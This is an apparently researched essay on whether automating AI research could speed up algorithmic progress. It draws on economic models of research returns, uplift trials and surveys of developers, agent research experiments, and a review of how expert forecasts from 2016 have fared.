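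Their method relies on companies responding to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace employees with compute will use much more compute per employee. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the company's compute per employee rises by 2%, σ is 2.

In their baseline specification, Whitfill and Wu measured compute in raw operations and estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the other, they measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments and that extra researchers without them add nothing.

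Both answers come from the same facts. Over the decade, wages fell as a share of the companies' research spending. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, so the companies appear to have switched to the cheaper input, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. But their models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power even as these experiments became more expensive, so they probably couldn't easily replace it with more researchers.

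The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year suggest it spent nine times as much on research and other development as on final training runs, though the categories differ. A uniform error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. The experiments specification is especially vulnerable to this problem because a constant ratio implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so one of the two inputs never varies.

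Whitfill and Wu also repeated the baseline analysis with different data and methods. σ fell to 1.49 when they used observations from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. A value below 1 means that labour and compute are complements. The 0.89 estimate should therefore reduce confidence that they are substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. The experiments specification gave values near or below zero every time.

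The truth probably lies between the two specifications. Companies learn from small experiments, or they wouldn't spend so much on them. But the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which shows that small experiments can badly underestimate a method.

The choice matters most for a software-only singularity. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1 and λ exceeds β, progress on fixed hardware can accelerate without limit. They cite earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who found mixed evidence but judged this possible. If σ is below 1, unlimited acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

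AI companies could produce better evidence on whether labour and compute are complements. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest the two are complements.

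### Bottlenecks between tasks

Research can also stall because AI does some tasks much better than others. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks that each take a month and must be done in sequence. If AI does nine of them instantly and the tenth still takes people a month, the project takes one month instead of ten. Making the AI faster at those nine tasks would not help, but having it also do half of the tenth instantly would cut the project to half a month.

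In economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, how much AI speeds up a field depends mainly on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also separates how much work AI does per unit of compute from the share of tasks it can do at all, which approaches 100% in the model but never reaches it.

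Such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the share of automated tasks rises fast enough, according to *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). The paper's model includes two reinforcing effects: advances in one research sector help others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. But a team that has not yet automated its research can't get a date from this simulation, because it assumes the research is already automated.

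AI systems with better judgement about which experiments to run could also ease the shortage of compute. *TasteVal* (2026) argues that they would get more progress from each unit of experimental compute.

### A ceiling on parallel research

Even with plenty of compute, there may be a limit to how much labour a team can use. The Jones model has no such limit, because each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. With the values in the worked example, a team 1.6 billion times larger would double its algorithmic efficiency in ten minutes.

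Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is a serious flaw in the standard models. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

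He therefore adds what he calls *parallelization technology*, the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount these tools can handle. Suppose the original team in the worked example could usefully grow to only three times its size. Hiring ten times as many people would then take its efficiency to 111 after ten years instead of 338, and most of the new researchers would add nothing.

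In AI research, the ceiling comes mainly from serial time and coordination. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each one. A million AI researchers also need different plans, and they have to learn from each other's results. Carlini's 16 agents had this coordination problem on a small scale until he found a way to divide up their work.

After AI automates research, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

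- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, it makes no difference, and the conclusions of the usual models stand.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

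Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the ceiling has. If so, the ceiling matters less for a team of people that doubles every year than for one that suddenly gains a million AI researchers. He also expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. This could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. The systems might also get more intelligent, which would speed up research even if the number working at once stayed the same.

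Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time. His example is the contest among programmers to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. Researchers would look for the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work, then test how far better coordination tools move that point. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of having more agents from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

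A university could afford to run a version of the experiment. It would probably overestimate the ceiling for frontier research, though, because training a small model takes minutes, while training a leading model can take months.

### Three hypothetical companies

Greenblatt, together with the forecaster Eli Lifland, tried to avoid estimating λ or σ at all. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute:

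| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading laboratory | Mixed, as at a fast-growing laboratory | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has automated its research. Its 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of work in one calendar year.

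Greenblatt's argument starts from the premise that SlowCorp would do badly. He thinks NormalCorp could match all of SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. He also claims that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Working time increases 50-fold in both steps, but staff increases fivefold in the step to NormalCorp and 50-fold in the step to AutomatedCorp. He made the second staff increase larger to allow for the growing difficulty of using more people at once.

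The remaining premise is that today's amount of labour is not special. Greenblatt imagines aliens who are as slow as SlowCorp's staff. They could worry that faster researchers would run out of compute, but a human company would prove them wrong. Unless there is a particular reason to think that returns fall sharply just above the human level, AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

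Someone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp can use the same reasoning to conclude that automation would achieve little. The comparison therefore tests whether a person's beliefs are consistent, but doesn't measure the effect of automation.

Greenblatt's guess of a 20-fold speedup already allows for severe bottlenecks. In the Jones model with λ = 0.5, researchers who think 50 times as fast would speed up progress 50-fold, and having 50 times as many researchers would multiply that by about seven, for a total of about 350. Someone who finds 20 too high because of limited compute must think compute holds back AutomatedCorp even more than Greenblatt assumes.

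*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* reproduces several objections from readers, along with the replies. Greenblatt had argued that research compute had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming either useless or the only thing that mattered, so the balance between labour and compute did not have to stay within a narrow range. One reader objected that the leading models had grown too, so the number of near-frontier experiments had not risen with compute. If those experiments are the bottleneck, the historical record doesn't show what happens when labour becomes abundant but they remain scarce.

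Greenblatt answered, with low confidence, that AutomatedCorp could work on smaller models, using about a thousandth of the compute to train them, and so run many more experiments near its new maximum model size. He estimated that this would set it back a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which it might quickly recover. The reader doubted that researchers could always learn what works from small models. Experiments on models the size of GPT-2 might never have led to today's reasoning models, because GPT-2 was too weak to learn to reason.

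Whitfill and Wu's two specifications differ on this same point. The evidence that some methods work much better at large scale supports the reader's view, but it doesn't show that small experiments are useless.

Another reader disputed the first premise. Companies have built their methods around the present mix of people and chips, so nobody today would know how to use SlowCorp's 625,000 chips per researcher. A SlowCorp that had always had so few people would have automated much more of its testing and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much. This objection seems right, and it makes the tenfold figure much less certain, because Greenblatt derived his lower bound for AutomatedCorp from his guess about SlowCorp.

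A third reader suspected that a thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and preferred an estimate of 10 to one of 20. Greenblatt replied that the speed of AutomatedCorp's researchers matters more than their number. Even with λ at 0.4, about the lowest value he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to making them five times as fast, and AutomatedCorp's researchers are already 50 times as fast.

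### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the Jones model to technology as a whole. They start from a future point when AI systems contribute as much to the world's research as people do, and ask how much technological progress the following decade would bring.

They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If human research effort grows 4% a year, productivity in the model grows 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which they treat as the normal pace. They calculate that fitting a century of such progress into ten years would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold, or roughly double every year. This assumes that effort jumps 21-fold at the start. If effort instead rises smoothly, the same equation requires it to multiply by about 2.2 each year, or 2,700-fold over the decade.

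In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, and the compute available for running AI systems doubles every year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. They calculate that productivity rises 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the normal pace.

The assumed growth in algorithmic efficiency may be too high if training runs have stopped growing. But if efficiency grew 1.9-fold a year, the fixed-scale rate in Forethought's example, research effort would still grow 3.8-fold a year, well above the 2.2-fold growth needed for a century of progress.

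The result also holds for fairly large changes in λ. The next table keeps the ten-million-fold growth in effort and adjusts β so that the model still gives 1.25% growth in normal times. The table's values come from an exact solution of the equation, which gives slightly less progress than the published figure.

| λ | β | Progress in the decade, in years at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 311 |
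| 0.75 | 2.4 | 280 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 219 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 86 |

So λ would have to be below about 0.3 for the decade to bring less than a century of progress.

The answer changes more if the equation makes growth depend on the logarithm of research effort, a possibility MacAskill and Moorhouse considered at Trammell's suggestion. Each doubling of effort then adds the same amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. They kept the present elasticity at 0.75 and left out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Under these assumptions, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year.

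That is 13 times the starting rate, so it seems to meet their definition of a tenfold speed-up. But growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort grows steadily, growth averages about seven times the starting rate over the decade, which amounts to 70 years of progress. Adding back the effect of ideas getting harder to find, with β at 2.4, cuts this to between 35 and 40 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this assumption.

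Economists have little basis for choosing between the two equations, because research effort grew perhaps 20- to 40-fold over the past century and the curves are hard to tell apart across that range. The forecast extends both curves across a ten-million-fold increase in effort.

Physical experiments could slow progress further. The equation treats all research as thinking, but drug trials take years and particle accelerators take decades to plan and build. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so fast fields such as mathematics and computer science could make up for slow ones. They add that abundant AI labour could design better experiments and replace some with simulations. A century of progress in mathematics would not make up for a missing vaccine, however, so the first reply depends on how much people value progress in each field.

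The calculation can't be applied directly to a single team's next ten years because it begins when AI already matches the world's human researchers. That might happen late in the decade or not at all.

### What survives a change of parameters

Across all the plausible values, a team of fixed size slows down as long as ideas get harder to find, and a team ten times larger makes faster progress, but less than ten times faster. With λ between 0.4 and 0.75, the larger team does in ten years what the smaller team would do in 25 to 56 years.

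σ also doesn't matter for a team that increases its researchers and its research compute in the same proportion. Ten times as much of both gives ten times the research effort, whether they are substitutes or complements, provided the team's largest models stay the same size. For most of the past decade, companies have increased both. σ matters if the mix changes sharply, because chips run short or AI labour becomes abundant.

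The final level of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain. Results for the larger team range from 21 to 73,000, a factor of more than 3,000. Ability is less uncertain than efficiency because, in the model of a compute slowdown, the time horizon rises with efficiency raised to the power of 0.454. The same results therefore range only from 4 to about 160 in time horizon. In the worked example, the larger team's eightfold advantage in efficiency would give it a time horizon only 2.6 times as long with equal training compute, a lead of about nine months at the trend since 2019.

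Conclusions about what happens after full automation are less secure. If σ is 0.5, unlimited AI labour on a fixed stock of chips only doubles research effort, but if σ is 2, the only limit is the one Trammell describes. A small increase in λ/β, from 0.8 to 1.1, can turn a slowdown into an explosion. Forecasters may therefore agree on every measurement so far and still disagree about the years after full automation, so they should publish separate forecasts for the years before and after it.

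## Studies of AI systems doing the team's own work

The economic models take a team's research labour as an input, and headcount alone no longer measures it. If AI tools double what each of 1,000 researchers can do, the team has the labour of 2,000. The gain could also grow during the decade. If it compounded at 50% a year, the same staff would supply about 58 times their original research labour after ten years, compared with twice as much if the gain stalled at a doubling.

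*Uplift* is how much faster or better people work with AI assistance than without it. Researchers have measured it in time saved, code written, products released and research completed, and their results differ widely.

### METR's trials of experienced developers

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure uplift, because chance decides which work is done with AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the trial's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. For each task, METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

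Those tools are now well out of date. METR began a new trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these estimates and thinks the real gains are probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

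In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Some developers ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. These problems will get worse as AI tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

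### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the same developers before and after they started using AI, but it is not a randomised trial. It uses records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year. The measure of output was the number of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before accepting them.

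The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise may have had nothing to do with AI, so He et al. compared each developer with coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use.

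Two stricter methods compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted. They gave gains of just 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. That seems plausible, but developers also chose when to adopt, and the keenest may have changed other habits in the month they adopted.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues had no measure of how useful the extra code was. They also consider the results an upper bound for the industry, because the company didn't limit spending. The monthly bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, or from under $2 to about $19 per pull request.

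The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Much of an AI laboratory's experimental code is recent, so 44% may be the better guide to the gain there.

Code review became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is somewhat reassuring, but many kinds of defect don't lead to a reversal.

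AI developers' public code shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without these traces, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with them. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

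### Why more code does not mean equally more progress

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not, using data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%.

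Demirer and colleagues think most of the gain was lost at later steps that still need human work. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and agree to release it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. With equal weights in the standard formula, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. That limit would rise if AI took over more of the testing and decisions.

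They also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match the number of new apps. This is weaker evidence than the release figures because people have limited time for apps, so a good new one may simply take users from another.

An AI laboratory's nearest equivalent of a release is a method that makes the next model better. A researcher who can write an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for chips to run it and then work out what the result means. If the idea was poor, faster coding only helps the laboratory find that out a little sooner.

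### Agents with an open research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do the research itself. It used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not have found the answers online. The researchers gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and extra money for computing. The papers' own authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then marked the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

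The agents did all the engineering without human help. They repaired faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The reviewers rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the failures came from poor judgement. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewing tools had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same problems.

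Twelve collaborators who study AI agents for a living made predictions beforehand. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

With only two papers, both rejected, the success rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence, though the low scores make such a rate hard to believe. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

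### Choosing experiments

Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn of P-Zero Research tested a narrower part of research judgement in October 2026. Their benchmark, *TasteVal*, has eight AI research tasks in areas such as choosing training data and training language models. They keep the details secret so that no model can learn the answers in advance. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes all the code so that programming skill isn't mistaken for research skill. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and the same limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

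Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models they tested, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the quality of their final results relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace.

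Both trends can be true because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. Suppose an expert scores 90 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that reaches 90 in 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5, while one that reaches 100 in the same time has a multiplier of 1, so an 11% higher score doubles the multiplier. The faster trend is therefore a guide to how soon a team will match a known result, and the slower one to how much better its results will be. The faster trend also covers only about three doublings. Extending it for ten years would give 40 doublings, or a trillion-fold gain, which is not a credible forecast.

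Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas. Most either tuned a standard recipe or combined published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this result doesn't show a difference between models and people. A 40-chip-hour task probably gives neither much reason to invent anything.

Claude Opus 4.8, whose papers the NeurIPS authors rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84 on *TasteVal*, close to the experts' level. The most likely reason for the contrast is that the benchmark provides a well-defined problem and a score after each attempt, while the agents writing papers had to decide what would count as an answer. Jaffe and Sherburn's results give this explanation some support. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, although the drop wasn't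 statistically significant with so few tasks. The benchmark also doesn't test judgement about which problems are worth solving, which a team would still have to supply.

### What workers and laboratories report

Surveys are cheaper than trials, and people inside AI companies can answer them without revealing secrets. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave a median answer of between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

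The gap makes sense, because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might build an interactive chart of some data in ten minutes instead of a day, but the chart may hardly matter to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Participants in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. In the survey, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about that result. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

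The laboratories' own figures are larger. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same publication as saying that each engineer merges eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Both figures count code, so they have the weakness that Demirer and colleagues found.

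In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are right, the increase could overstate how much work Claude has taken over from people, because the total amount of work may have grown. For example, if people lead 100 pieces of work in both February and August, and in August Claude also leads 35 small ones that nobody would previously have attempted, Claude's share in August is 26%.

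OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced in *Research acceleration* in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. In July the company had said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't mention this in the model's 81-page system card, where it describes its testing.

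Laboratories have also tested models against their own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. On optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a number such as a program's speed, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but the models' success rates on complex debugging are still low.

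METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has not quite doubled since October 2025. The eightfold rise in code per engineer doesn't cover exactly the same period, but it clearly didn't bring a comparable rise in the pace of progress.

### When AI progress could sustain its own acceleration

Uplift matters most if it leads to more uplift. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help researchers find better algorithms. Most technologies help improve themselves in some way, as when engineers use computers to design computers, so such a loop doesn't guarantee acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions the loop would produce *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the team adds no people or chips.

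Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of ability × points of ability from better algorithms > 1

Ability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the Jones model, which Cunningham and colleagues set at 1 because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. From the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, they estimate that a 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds 6.5 points. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, the effect of ability on research productivity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point must raise productivity by at least 15%.

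If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the model's score rises by about 4.5 points. The remaining improvements are then harder to find, and with a return of 1 the team needs twice the research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. If each point adds 15% to the team's research effort, 4.5 points roughly double it. If each point adds less, efficiency growth slows unless the team also adds people or chips.

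To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave no uplift at the start, and that it now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey:

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point.

This is below 15%, so the loop does not seem to be sustaining its own acceleration yet. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, 4.5 points take roughly four months, so a laboratory would meet the condition if AI doubled its research productivity about that often. In METR's survey, the median worker thought the value multiplier had risen from 1.3 to 2 in a year.

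### The weakest inputs

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for the gain in research effort per point. They consider the fourfold uplift, which comes from Anthropic's staff rating themselves, very likely too high. The table shows how the comparison changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
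|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Uplift of 2, the top of the range of medians in METR's survey | 15% | 4% |
| Uplift of 4, but only on labour, at a third of research costs | 15% | 3% |
| Uplift of 8, from merged lines of code | 15% | 13% |
| Return to research of 0.8 | 19% | 9% |
| Return to research of 2.1 | 7% | 9% |
| Productivity doubled over the last 4 points | 15% | 17% |

The conclusion depends on the return to research rather than on the uplift figure. Even if the eightfold rise in merged code were an eightfold rise in research productivity, the gain would fall short of 15%. But if the return to research is 2.1, the highest value that the published growth rates imply, a 9% gain per point is enough.

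The last row may be the most important one for a forecast, because an average over the past can stay below the threshold after the current gain has passed it. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If AI had doubled researchers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the current gain would be above the threshold.

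OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, so the growth could have been from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly matter, or from 0.3% to 30%, which would mean the laboratory now works very differently.

Jaffe and Sherburn add the gain from choosing better experiments, which the calibration leaves out. On *TasteVal*, the recent trend is one doubling per 4.6 points, or about 15% per point, which nearly meets the threshold by itself. But the gain applies only to the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. They calculate that in a fully automated laboratory, acceleration would sustain itself for most plausible values of the remaining input, which is how much research gains from more capable AI researchers. If people still account for a third of research spending,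 acceleration would sustain itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

If that is roughly right, automation could speed up research very unevenly over the ten years. A laboratory might automate most of its research with only a moderate gain in speed, then accelerate sharply when AI takes over the rest. The acceleration could also be short. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code using 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. They expect AI to help most with work of this kind, where results are easy to check, so progress may come in spurts.

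A laboratory could measure the benefit from extra capability directly by running a randomised trial, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. The simplest version would give some researchers a new model a few weeks before their colleagues. People refused to take part when METR asked them to work without AI, but few would refuse this trial because everyone would still have a good AI system. The trial would have to be large. Claude Opus 4.8 scores only one point more than Opus 4.7, so the trial would need to detect a difference of around 15%, and METR's interval for its 47 new developers was 24 percentage points wide.

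## Expert forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

No trial has yet shown how much a better model speeds up research, so every ten-year forecast depends partly on judgement. Experts have published such judgements for more than fifty years, usually about machines that match people at most kinds of work. Two forecasts from 2016 are now ten years old, and both had unusually clear definitions.

### Two forecasts from 2016

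In an evidence review for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser wanted to forecast *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning AI able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". To make this testable, he suggested requiring the machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list. It would be allowed up to six months' training and could cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.

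Muehlhauser "confidently" predicted that no such machine would exist within ten years, and he was right. AI agents now do a large share of some companies' programming, but no system can do the jobs of nurses, plumbers and most other people who work with their hands, at any price. Even in desk work, OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the company's research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

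He was less sure than "confidently" suggests. His 70% interval for the arrival date ran from 10 to 120 years, and he called it unstable. If he put equal chances on either side of that interval, he gave the machine about a 15% chance of arriving by 2026. Suppose another forecaster had given it 1%. Both would have been right, and the result favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only

0.99 / 0.85 ≈ 1.16.

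One correct forecast of this kind is very weak evidence of who understood the subject better. Nobody can score the interval until the machine is built or 2136 passes.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the same organisation, thought there was at least a 10% chance of *transformative AI* within 20 years (by 2036). The term means AI that would bring about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was much more confident that the chance was at least 1%.

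Karnofsky also listed developments that would probably count. AI systems might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a transition. They might do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, without human help and at a cost similar to that of employing people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons might drive the transition directly.

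None of this has happened as of late 2026. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August was less than 0.1% of world economic output. But the forecast runs until 2036, and even then the outcome may not show whether it was right, because if the true chance was 10%, transformative AI would still fail to arrive nine times out of ten.

### Lists of missing abilities

Both men relied partly on listing what AI systems could not yet do and estimating how long each gap would take to close. Muehlhauser's examples were hierarchical planning, long-term memory, and combining logical reasoning with statistical learning. He had seen nobody, himself included, base the estimates on much more than gut feeling.

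He illustrated the approach with video games. In 2016 the most general system could not beat every game for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Someone might therefore have guessed that AI would need at least 15 more years to beat people at every PlayStation 3 game. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games in 2020. The PlayStation guess will be right only if no AI system beats people at every PlayStation 3 game before 2031.

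Karnofsky went through the main technical obstacles with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He acknowledged that they were his friends and not a representative sample, but he trusted these long discussions more than surveys, whose respondents mostly answered without preparation. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

A list of gaps is more useful to critics than a bare date because they can argue about each item. A forecast based on such a list can still be too early, because forecasters leave out obstacles they haven't noticed, or too late, because they may count several gaps as separate projects when one method will close them all. For example, OpenAI's researchers did not need separate programmes for translation, summarising and simple coding, because larger language models improved at all three.

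### Surveys and the wording of questions

Muehlhauser thought the best survey available in 2016 was by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who wrote to the 100 most-cited living AI scientists and got 29 replies. The median answers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. It did not arrive by 2024, an outcome the median answers implied was 90% likely.

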